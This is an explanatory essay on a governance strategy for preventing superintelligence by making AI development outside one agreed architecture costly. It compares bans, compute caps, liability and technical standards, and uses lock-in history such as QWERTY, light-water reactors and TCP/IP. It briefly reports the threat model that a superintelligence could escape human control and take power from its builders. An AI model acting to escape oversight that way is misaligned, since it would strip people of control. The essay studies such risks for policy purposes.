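# Arguments for and against preventing superintelligence by making it costly to develop outside an agreed architecture

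## What is being proposed?

Preventing superintelligence through a shared architecture is an AI governance strategy that relies more on making other designs costly to develop than on banning them. Developers and governments would settle on one design for advanced AI, the agreed architecture, and develop only that design further. An outside developer, meaning a company, state or group that built advanced AI some other way, would face extra expense, delay and the risk of penalties. The hope is that few would then try. No single author seems to have published the whole strategy. Its parts come from people working on technical standards, AI system design and bans, most of whom had other purposes.

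### Superintelligence, and why some people want to prevent it

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator can beat any person, but only at arithmetic. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in research, programming, negotiation, military planning and almost any other mental work. This definition is close to the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025.

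Politicians use the word more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Congress members Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If the bill passed, a developer could break the law without building anything superhuman. President Donald Trump has applied the term to AI in general. Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. So his promise in the same speech to "only encourage super intelligence", which Mint quoted in *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, applied to the whole industry.

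People who want to prevent superintelligence worry most about control. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, that nobody could control or predict superintelligence, and that it would take power from whoever built it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks.) If Aguirre is right, a government would lose power even if it built superintelligence first. Signatories of the institute's letter also fear that people will lose their economic role and civil liberties, and some fear human extinction.

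Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes a United Nations science report that warns of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

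Many people reject the warnings or want superintelligence anyway, and several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Trump likened the warnings to those about climate change, which he also dismisses, and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a middle position. He signed the letter but thinks advanced AI could help solve major global problems, as Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He wants scientists to work out first how to design systems that cannot harm people. The signatories ask for a prohibition that would end once there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. In a poll that the institute released with the letter, 64% of Americans wanted to wait for scientific agreement, though the institute commissioned the poll and organised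 the campaign.

### Three ways to prevent a technology

Governments can try to prevent superintelligence by forbidding it, blocking access to the inputs it needs, or supporting an alternative so well that leaving it isn't worthwhile. A town that wants to get rid of wood-burning stoves has similar options. It can outlaw them, stop the sale of firewood, or supply every house with cheap heat and charge so much for chimney inspections that hardly anyone uses a stove.

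A bill from Sanders and Casar would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence outright. Individuals who tried would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, and advanced AI development would pause until the agency had rules in place. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

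Denying inputs means withholding something a developer cannot do without, which for AI is mostly computing power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders freely. Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. Inspectors could check compliance with the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Aguirre concedes that the caps would become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and might have to tighten as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty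 centered on limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research.

Aguirre's plan also shows how a government might make it unprofitable to depart from the agreed architecture. The developer of a system that combined high capability, high generality and high autonomy would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if it had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the firms responsible. If a system lacked one of the three properties, its developer could claim a safe harbour and be liable only if at fault. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, would avoid the enhanced liability because the car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre hopes the risk to companies' leaders and money would deter them from building systems with the dangerous combination, but also wants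 judges to have the power to order a halt if it did not.

A shared architecture would use the same approach, but with one specified design instead of a list of safer properties. The cost barrier is the extra expense, delay and expected penalty that a developer faces by working outside the agreed architecture rather than within it. An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion fine adds $100 million.

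The proposal differs from a ban partly in degree, because bans also impose penalties, such as prison terms. Unlike a bare ban, however, it would also reward compliance. If the strategy worked, developers who followed the agreed architecture would get compatible components, experienced staff, willing customers and lighter legal treatment. The proposal therefore centres on making it unprofitable to depart from that architecture. It usually also borrows from bans and input controls, since laws have to supply the penalties and restrictions on chips can make work outside the agreement slow and expensive.

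### What "architecture" can cover

An architecture is the plan of a thing, as distinct from its contents, in the way that a house's floor plan is distinct from its furniture. AI researchers often use the word narrowly, for the internal structure of a single model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the existing definitions muddled. It proposes that a model consists of an architecture plus trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. An agreed architecture could cover only the model, or it could also cover the training, the surrounding system and the chips it all runs on.

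Most leading models already share one internal structure, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A transformer passes data through successive layers of simple processing units, and an "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that settle the meaning of a sentence. An agreement at this level might require or rule out a certain arrangement of layers, such as recurrent depth, in which a model passes information repeatedly through the same layers so that it can reason further without writing text.

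During pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Recently, they have trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. They are also called readable reasoning because they are in human language and people can inspect them. Rules that cover only a model's layers might not keep its reasoning readable, since two models with identical structures can learn different habits of reasoning from different training.

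Developers then combine models into products. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and other components. Many systems also include scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. A standard at this level could specify which model does each task, what each model can access, and where a person must approve the next step. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes one such arrangement, with many task-focused services in place of a single general agent.

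Rules can be built into hardware. Many phones, for example, contain chip features that let them install only approved operating software. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre suggests similar features for AI chips, which might connect only to other chips on a list or run only as much computation as a licence allows. Chips could also help produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power that went into a model. This last feature could matter most for a shared architecture, because a developer could use it to show rivals that a training run had followed the agreed procedure.

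Developers can depart from an agreement at any level it leaves out. A similar issue came up when regulators argued that the facial recognition company Clearview AI violated privacy rights. The company replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of facial data. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the European Union, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of definitions. Still, an outside developer could similarly argue that its model complies and only the software around it is different.

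### Standards, switching costs and lock-in

A standard is a published technical specification that many parties follow, by choice or because a law requires it. For example, a shipping container from one country fits a crane in another because their makers use the same dimensions. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes standards by why people follow them. Network standards, such as those for Wi-Fi, need little enforcement because a device that ignores them cannot connect to the others. Enforced standards, such as those for pollution, need somebody to inspect, certify or punish, because a factory that ignores them saves money while its neighbours bear the harm.

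Enforced standards can spread widely even when they are expensive. Certification under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, could cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet in 2017 there were more than 360,000 certifications across 171 countries. Cihon attributes this largely to the reputation that firms gain with regulators, and adds that the standard clearly has not solved the larger environmental problems. An agreed architecture would share features with both kinds of standard. An ordinary developer might adopt it for compatibility, as with Wi-Fi, but a developer who expected a huge gain from superintelligence would, like a polluter, have an incentive not to comply unless the standard was enforced.

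A switching cost is what a user or developer loses by moving from one technology to another. An AI developer who left the agreed architecture, for example, might have to rewrite software, retrain staff and repeat safety tests. Some technologies also have increasing returns, meaning they become more attractive as more people adopt them, as the telephone did when there were more people to call. Early choices or accidents can then shape later outcomes, regardless of which option was best at first. Economists call this path dependence.

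"Lock-in" has two meanings. Technological lock-in is a state in which a technology stays dominant because switching away from it costs too much, even if a better one exists. A country that found a better design of electric plug would probably keep the old one, because switching would mean replacing every wall socket and the plug on every appliance. Long-term lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or holders of power become so entrenched that they last for a very long time. A small example is a charity that must still follow the wishes of a founder who died two centuries ago. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether AGI could make institutions highly stable. They examine past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values.

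The shared-architecture strategy is meant to produce technological lock-in. This is in tension with the demand for a prohibition that ends when scientists and the public are satisfied, because a legislature would struggle to undo a design that a whole industry had come to depend on, whereas it can repeal a ban with one vote.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand dates from 2019, when Cihon, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that international standards could spread safe practices and build trust among competing laboratories and states. Cihon wanted standards to make development safer, not to stop superintelligence. In a report published by the same institute that year, Drexler hoped to replace the usual picture of a single superintelligent agent with one of many services, but expected those services to be superintelligent collectively, so this was not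 a plan for prevention either. Prohibition gained prominence with the Future of Life Institute's letter, which Bloomberg covered in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* on 22 October 2025 and which has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025, and the bill by Sanders and Casar in September 2026. That same month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's turn as host of the G20 in 2027 to press for a "single set of global principles and standards" on AI, as The Independent News reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at UN General Assembly*. Such standards could cover testing or disclosure while leaving developers free to build any design.

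## What is the argument for a shared architecture?

The argument for a shared architecture has five premises. The wording here is a reconstruction, but most of the premises have defenders.

1. Early technical choices can steer a technology for decades.
2. Some architecture would give people most of the benefits of advanced AI without leading to superintelligence.
3. Governments and companies can make it much more costly to build advanced AI outside that architecture.
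4. The cost barrier can outlast the temptation to leave.
5. The resulting lock-in would be better than what would happen otherwise.

If all five are true, developers and governments should settle on such an architecture and make it costly to build anything else.

### What each premise claims

Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, illustrate premise 1. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one become the standard. The paper concludes that early technical and political decisions about AI will shape its path too. But the standard gauge did not stop engineers from building much faster and more powerful trains. An agreed architecture would have to restrict what AI systems can do, and the history of gauges is no evidence that a standard can do this.

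The fullest defence of premise 2 is *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human in which Aguirre argues that "tool AI" could supply almost everything people want from AGI. Tool AI lacks at least one of high capability, generality and autonomy. Medical researchers, for example, would get powerful specialised tools rather than be replaced by a data centre full of digital geniuses. Developers could also combine limited systems under human supervision, so that only the whole was both general and highly capable. Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer to arrive. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects the sacrifices to be larger than Aguirre hopes. A combination of limited systems might also become superintelligent, as Drexler expected of a similar collection of services, and it would then fail premise 2 even though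 it provided the benefits.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. A government might impose a very high cost today that deters nobody in five years, because the forbidden system has become cheap to build. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a developer with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Likewise, if a barrier multiplied an outside developer's computing costs by ten, better methods would cancel the increase in a little over two years unless governments kept raising the barrier. Progress in methods might slow if fewer people worked on them, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

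Premise 5 compares the lock-in with its alternatives, and one drawback of the lock-in is that people would have to wait for any benefits of safe superintelligence. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for some years, but maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a delay of more than a few years would generally be bad for people alive today. An architecture that held for decades would therefore need a stronger defence than a short pause would, such as evidence that superintelligence would remain uncontrollable.

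### Why the conclusion needs all five

If early choices did not persist, developers would drop the agreed architecture when a more attractive design appeared. Only penalties could hold them to it, so the strategy would amount to a ban. If no architecture satisfied premise 2, the parties would have to choose between a design that led to superintelligence and one that few people wanted to use. If outside development stayed cheap, anyone could leave the agreed architecture. If the barrier did not last long enough, the strategy would only postpone superintelligence, which might still be worthwhile but is a more modest aim. And if the lock-in were worse than the alternatives, the strategy would do harm if it succeeded.

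Someone can find all five premises plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

The premises also affect one another. Developers would have less reason to abandon an architecture with more benefits, so a strong case for premise 2 makes premise 4 more likely. High switching costs would help the barrier last but make a bad choice of architecture harder to correct, which counts against premise 5.

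### Compared with a ban, alignment research and racing

A shared architecture would give countries and companies something to join, which a ban alone would not. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt restraints that lack a serious plan for harmless uses or for approving further development, although he grants that "just shut it all down" is simpler.

Actual proposals for a ban include more than this comparison suggests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe AI applications. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the pro-ban If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also says governments should make it "difficult and costly" to get round a treaty. The main attraction of a shared architecture over a ban is therefore that its members could keep improving their systems.

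A shared architecture might also make governments less afraid of inspections. An international body would need to know how a new system worked before approving it, and Carlsmith expects governments to fear that inspectors would pass their secrets to rivals. Countries that already shared a published design would have fewer secrets to protect. But the leading country would have to give up much of its lead to join, and Carlsmith thinks its national security officials would find that very hard to accept.

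Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Relying on it alone is risky because nobody knows how long it will take, and competing companies may build superintelligence before it is finished. A cost barrier would give researchers more time. Carlsmith argues that time would matter even if AI systems did most of the research, and wants any restraint to leave room for experiments on real AI systems. That could be difficult under a shared architecture, because researchers might need to study designs that the agreement excluded, and findings about the permitted design might not apply to them.

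People who favour racing argue that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper uses game theory to examine the assumption that pausing is against a state's own interest.

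Carlsmith doubts that assumption too. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence, 60% if a rival country builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. There is a strong case for rushing if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. This resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

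Extending the example slightly shows how a cost barrier could give more countries a reason to stay in the agreement. Let extinction be worth 0, and a world led by one's own country be worth 1. If the rival holds back, rushing has an average value of 0.5, and holding back has 0.9 times the value of a world that the two countries shape together. A country should therefore hold back if it values the shared world at more than about 0.56. If leaving the agreement lowered the value of rushing by 0.1, to 0.4, that threshold would fall to about 0.44.

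The penalty would have to be far larger for a government that saw no danger. Such a government would value rushing at the full 1, so if it valued the shared world at 0.6, only a penalty above 0.4 would deter it. Carlsmith likewise warns that a country that dismisses the risks may rush whatever others do.

### Standards as a foundation

Cihon's 2019 case for international standards bears mostly on premise 3. Cihon argued that a standard could reduce long-term risks if its adoption shifted funding away from opaque, insecure and unsafe methods. This is close to a cost barrier, since a method that loses its funding becomes harder to pursue. Standards can also spread through commerce, because governments can require them in public contracts and multinational companies can demand them of suppliers. A company that has to meet a strict rule in one large market may want its competitors to face the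 same rule elsewhere. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, DuPont lobbied for a global agreement to ban them.

A developer is more likely to accept a limit if it believes its rivals have done the same. Cihon suggested that laboratories could publicly commit to particular standards, which would reveal something about their practices without exposing everything they knew. Modest agreements can also lead to stricter ones. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for instance, provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries adopted worldwide and enforced.

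Cihon acknowledged that World Trade Organization rules, which favour international standards for products, do not cover basic AI research and let countries deviate for urgent reasons of national security. Standards for fundamental research would have no precedent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that uneven adoption could move development to countries with weaker oversight. Cihon also expected standards to make AI development more efficient, which would help anyone who followed the agreed architecture but might speed up the field.

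O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the case in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They describe how good practice often becomes law in the United States. Safety experts in industry converge on a practice, a private standards organisation writes a precise specification for it, and lawmakers then pass a law that refers to the specification. In the European Union, lawmakers often pass a general rule first and leave the details to standards organisations. Either route could help with premise 3, because a government cannot penalise work outside an architecture until somebody has defined what counts as outside. American antitrust law also gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, so competing laboratories could work on a specification together with less legal risk.

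According to the same post, industry employees hold many of the seats in standards organisations, so companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, and the process favours uniformity over experiment. Cihon added in a comment that it is difficult to influence the most advanced developers through standards. O'Keefe and colleagues like standards partly because organisations can update them faster than legislators can change laws, and they want a body that could revise AI standards very rapidly. This also fits poorly with the shared-architecture strategy, which relies on lock-in to a standard that is hard to leave.

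Some companies now support part of this programme. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards for the most advanced systems. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these standards could cover how to measure capabilities, supervise automated research and report incidents, but would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. OpenAI also said developers should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors, unless they can do so safely and keep meaningful human control. This limit on how developers build AI would fit into an agreed architecture, though OpenAI's proposal is still far from a single permitted design.

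### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's main proposal is that governments and companies prepare ways to slow or steer AI development, and use them if the evidence shows that safety requires it. He calls this "building the brakes". A country can do this without deciding that superintelligence is always a mistake, so people who disagree about the danger could still support it.

Carlsmith provides some of the best support for premise 3. A few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply chain for specialised chips, which gives governments a way to obstruct unauthorised projects. He also supports a limited version of premise 5, since he thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years to improve safety. But he worries that in practice international restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian countries catch up.

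He gives much less support to premise 4. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for a few years, and perhaps much longer. But algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, which he considers a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to pauses lasting decades. He also treats tool AI as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence, and thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence. Someone who wants permanent prevention can use his case for being able to slow or stop development, but would need another argument for never resuming it.

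### Why act early?

Advocates of early action claim that choosing an architecture is cheap now and will be expensive later. A railway company with ten miles of track can change its gauge in a few weeks, but one with ten thousand miles has to rebuild a network that its customers use every day. Switching costs in AI could grow similarly with each new product, trained engineer and specialised chip.

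Politics may make a late change even harder. Cihon urged researchers to join standards bodies "sooner rather than later", before AI became as contentious as mobile phone networks. By the time engineers were writing the 5G mobile standards, companies had valuable patents at stake and the United States was treating China's influence over the standards as a security threat. O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated that reforming the existing standards organisations or creating new ones would take several years, so a government that waited for a crisis might have no suitable specification to adopt. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

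But acting early also has disadvantages. People know less about which designs are safe, so they are more likely to choose badly. They may also have less political support. Carlsmith expects the will to restrain AI to grow as its effects become harder to deny. If he is right, an agreement that is impossible today might become possible after a few alarming years. Whether waiting is a mistake depends on whether the cost of changing course grows faster than the willingness to pay it.

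It is also unclear whether choices made now would still count as early. Most leading models are already transformers, and companies have built their software and much of their expertise around them. If early choices are as persistent as premise 1 requires, the easiest time to choose a different internal structure has probably passed. An agreement that kept the transformer but restricted how developers train models and combine them into systems would have less to undo.

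## When does a technical standard shape what comes after it?

Early technical choices can shape a technology for decades if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how this happens. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) starts with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. If slightly more of them happen to keep left, keeping left becomes a little safer, so more people do it, and soon everyone does. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and paying a few drivers to keep right would not reverse the result.

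Economists were slow to accept the idea. Arthur needed six years and 14 rewrites to get the paper published in a journal in 1989, according to IIASA, the research institute that issued the first version.

### Arthur's model of two technologies

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. A technology's worth to someone is its basic value to that person plus a fixed amount for each person already using it.

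Suppose B's fans value B at 10 units more than A before anyone has adopted either, and each existing user adds 0.5 units to the value of the standard they use. If A has *a* users and B has *b*, a B fan compares 0.5*a* with 10 + 0.5*b*, and so chooses A once it leads by more than 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 users. After that, every newcomer, including B's fans, adds to A's lead, and B never gains another user.

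Before that point, A's lead goes up by one when an A fan arrives and down by one when a B fan arrives, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. Arthur shows that one side must eventually get far enough ahead that both kinds of fan choose it. Each side's chance of winning depends on how strongly people prefer their favorite. If A's fans preferred A by 15 units, B would need a lead of more than 30 to win them over, and A would win about 60% of the time.

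A government could improve those odds cheaply at the start. Giving A ten users before anyone else chose would raise A's chance of winning to about 79%. The same help would be useless to the losing side later on. If A led by 100 users, its lead would be worth 50 units to a newcomer, so one who preferred B by 10 units would still need a subsidy of more than 40 to choose it. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it from the start. He warns that a small subsidy to a technology that has fallen far behind will achieve nothing, while a large one may drive out the leader.

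Lock-in, where an early lead makes a technology hard to displace, would help an agreed architecture if the competition is still close, but hurt it if AI developers have already settled on something else. Lock-in also depends on increasing returns, which not every technology has. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best sites for dams. Even where returns increase, they may level off before one technology has won. The two technologies can then share the market, which would allow a developer outside the agreed architecture to survive.

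### How lock-in ends

Technological lock-in can end because a rival keeps improving. Suppose A's lead stays at 100 users, worth 50 units, while B's own advantage starts at 10 units and grows by 5 a year as engineers improve B. After eight years, B's advantage reaches 50 units (10 + 5 × 8) and matches A's lead. From then on, newcomers choose B.

If A gained four more users a year than B, its network advantage would grow by 2 units a year, and B would need more than 13 years to catch up instead of eight. If A gained ten more a year, B would never catch up. Without any network growth, a fixed penalty of 20 units on anyone who chose B would extend the original eight years to 12. To stop B from ever catching up, the penalty would have to rise by 5 units every year, as fast as B improved.

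People who already use A have another reason to stay, because they would face a switching cost that newcomers do not. The online notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* give the usual condition for leaving, which is that the gain from the new technology, with future years discounted, must exceed the switching cost. Otherwise each user does best by staying as long as the others stay, even if all would be better off moving together.

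Arthur's adopters never look ahead, which is convenient for the mathematics but unrealistic for AI companies. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the whole debate, reproduces an example from Arthur in which everyone has the same tastes and B improves faster with use:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
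| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The first person chooses A, since 10 is more than 4, and so does everybody after that. B would match A at 30 users and beat it from then on, but nobody ever chooses it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that an owner of B could profit by selling it below cost until it had enough users, then raising the price. Puffert replies that people often cannot tell in advance which technology will improve most, so they may settle on the worse one before anybody knows it is worse.

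Superintelligence fits the critics' argument better than Puffert's. Many developers already expect it to be enormously valuable, and some have enough money to lose billions on an unfashionable design for years. Lock-in is strongest when nobody has noticed the alternative or nobody owns it, but a developer working outside the agreed architecture would own the alternative.

### Keyboards and coal wagons

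The most famous historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes settled on the layout in 1873 because the typebars on his early typewriter kept jamming. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made it the standard case of path dependence. In David's account, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Sholes's early typewriter soon went out of use, but its layout has lasted about 150 years.

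David thought there was a better layout to switch to, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. But *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to it. A 1944 US Navy study had reported speed gains of as much as 75% after retraining, but Liebowitz and Margolis identified serious flaws in it (Interesting Thing of the Day, *The Dvorak keyboard layout*). In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed 100 hours of training on Dvorak to get back to their old speed. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, they then did no better than QWERTY typists who had spent the time practising.

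More recent estimates of Dvorak's advantage are small. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put it at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. At 5%, a typist would have to type for about 2,000 hours to recover 100 hours of retraining, so most people would sensibly not switch. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argues that the layout was not an accident, and that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

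QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that a standard can outlive the reason for choosing it, but only when the alternative is slightly better. Similarly, many engineers would choose a broader railway gauge if they could start again, but do not think the improvement would repay the cost of conversion. Developers who left an agreed architecture to build superintelligence would expect a far larger gain than 5% or 10%.

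Britain's coal wagons are a better test because the loss was large. British railways kept using very small wagons until after the Second World War. Scott, whose research Puffert describes, estimates that modern wagons under railway control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons, arguing that they allowed small deliveries and saved on road haulage, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

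The railways could not easily replace the small wagons. Collieries and other businesses owned many of them, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The problem was soon solved after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. The small wagons survived for decades partly because of who owned them and what the law required. This suggests that law can help hold an industry to an inferior design, but that the design may not last much longer than the law.

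### Nuclear reactors and internet protocols

Light-water nuclear reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, are a closer parallel to a shared architecture. The US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines, and Admiral Hyman Rickover strongly favoured light water. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how Rickover's team then adapted a naval design for the country's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The government was in a hurry to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

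The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water won because of this head start. Engineers learned more about light water with each reactor they built, so it was the rational choice for the next one, even though other designs might have been better if they had received the same attention. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but light water has now dominated for decades.

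Light water also had merits. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine, the USS Seawolf, and found it less reliable than light water. No one has developed a rival design as thoroughly, so Cowan's suggestion that another could have been superior is hard to test.

A company that wants to build a different kind of reactor today has to make up for its competitors' decades of experience operating light-water reactors. It also has to satisfy regulators whose rules developed alongside those reactors, which Nuclear Engineering International considers a formidable barrier, especially in countries that follow the prescriptive American approach. The article lists three things that could help a new design succeed: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market in which the design can mature, such as industrial heat or waste management. A crisis is unlikely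 to help, according to the article, because a public that lost confidence in light-water reactors would probably turn against nuclear power altogether.

Licensing rules written for one AI design could have a similar effect. However, a new reactor is a huge construction project that nobody can hide or try out cheaply, whereas AI researchers can test a new idea on a small model before spending much. The light-water design also never limited the nuclear industry's power output, because utilities built larger and larger reactors of the same basic kind.

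Official support is not always enough for a standard to prevail, as the history of the internet shows. In the late 1970s the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of rules for connecting computers from different manufacturers. Governments in Europe and North America backed it, and from 1990 American federal agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new networking equipment. But researchers had already spent years using TCP/IP, a rival set of protocols that the US Defense Department had funded. ARPANET, the department's research network, had switched to TCP/IP in 1983, and a popular version of the Unix operating system included it.

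Each network that adopted TCP/IP gave others another reason to use it. Switching away would have meant changing the software on every connected machine or running two systems side by side. Most people could abandon OSI easily because they had never depended on it. Agencies could buy equipment that supported OSI and keep using TCP/IP. The United States dropped its OSI requirement in 1995, after about five years, and TCP/IP still carries the internet's traffic more than four decades after ARPANET adopted it.

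Both OSI and the protocols that beat it had government backing, so the outcome was not simply a victory of the market over the state. The winning protocols, funded by the Defense Department, had working networks and a growing number of users while the OSI committees were still writing specifications. An agreed architecture that existed mainly as a specification could lose in the same way to whatever developers were already using.

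### Signs of lock-in in AI

AI researchers have their own version of Arthur's theory. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, in which many-layered networks learn patterns from large amounts of data.

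In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) retell the history of deep learning. Researchers had many of the key ideas by the 1980s but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, partly because they lacked a suitable chip. The chip that eventually helped them, the graphics processing unit (GPU), came from the video game industry. Deep learning then attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, and these improved deep learning further.

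Klinger and colleagues also tried to measure whether AI research had become narrower. They used software to sort papers from a large online archive by topic, and found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years. Research that involved companies tended to be less varied than university research, and more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other AI methods, social and ethical questions, and uses in fields such as health.

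These results are consistent with lock-in, but also with researchers choosing deep learning because it was the best method. The study counted what people worked on, not how much they would lose by working on something else. It also describes the field before ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues saw the narrowing as a reason for governments to protect variety in AI research, whereas a shared architecture would deliberately reduce it.

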